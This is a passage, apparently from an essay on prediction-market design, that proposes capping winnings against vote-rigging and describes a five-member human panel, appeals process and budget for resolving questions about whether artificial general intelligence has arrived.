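A delay doesn't help if Arena never notices the attack. The exchange should also cap each trader's winnings well below the cost of rigging the vote. That cost depends mostly on Arena's defences, so the exchange should review the cap whenever those defences change.

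### A resolver for artificial general intelligence

A question about AGI needs a panel, because even careful criteria will leave room for reasonable people to disagree. Five members would be enough to cover several fields even if one resigned. The question's author should name them and their substitutes before trading starts, since the question may stay open for ten years. None of them should work for an AI company, own shares in one or hold a position in the market. Language models can collect evidence for the panel but should not vote.

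The panel would publish a draft decision with its reasons and accept objections for two weeks. A separate group of three would then hear appeals, but only on whether the panel had misread the criteria or missed important evidence. Without that limit, an appeal would just replace five people's judgment with that of three others.

If each of the five panelists spent 20 hours on the case at $150 an hour, the decision would cost $15,000 before any appeal. That is too much for a small market, but reasonable for a forecast that governments or companies intend to use. Whoever wants the forecast should set the money aside at the start. The panel should also publish how its members voted, because a three-to-two vote for Yes is much weaker evidence that AGI has arrived than a unanimous one.
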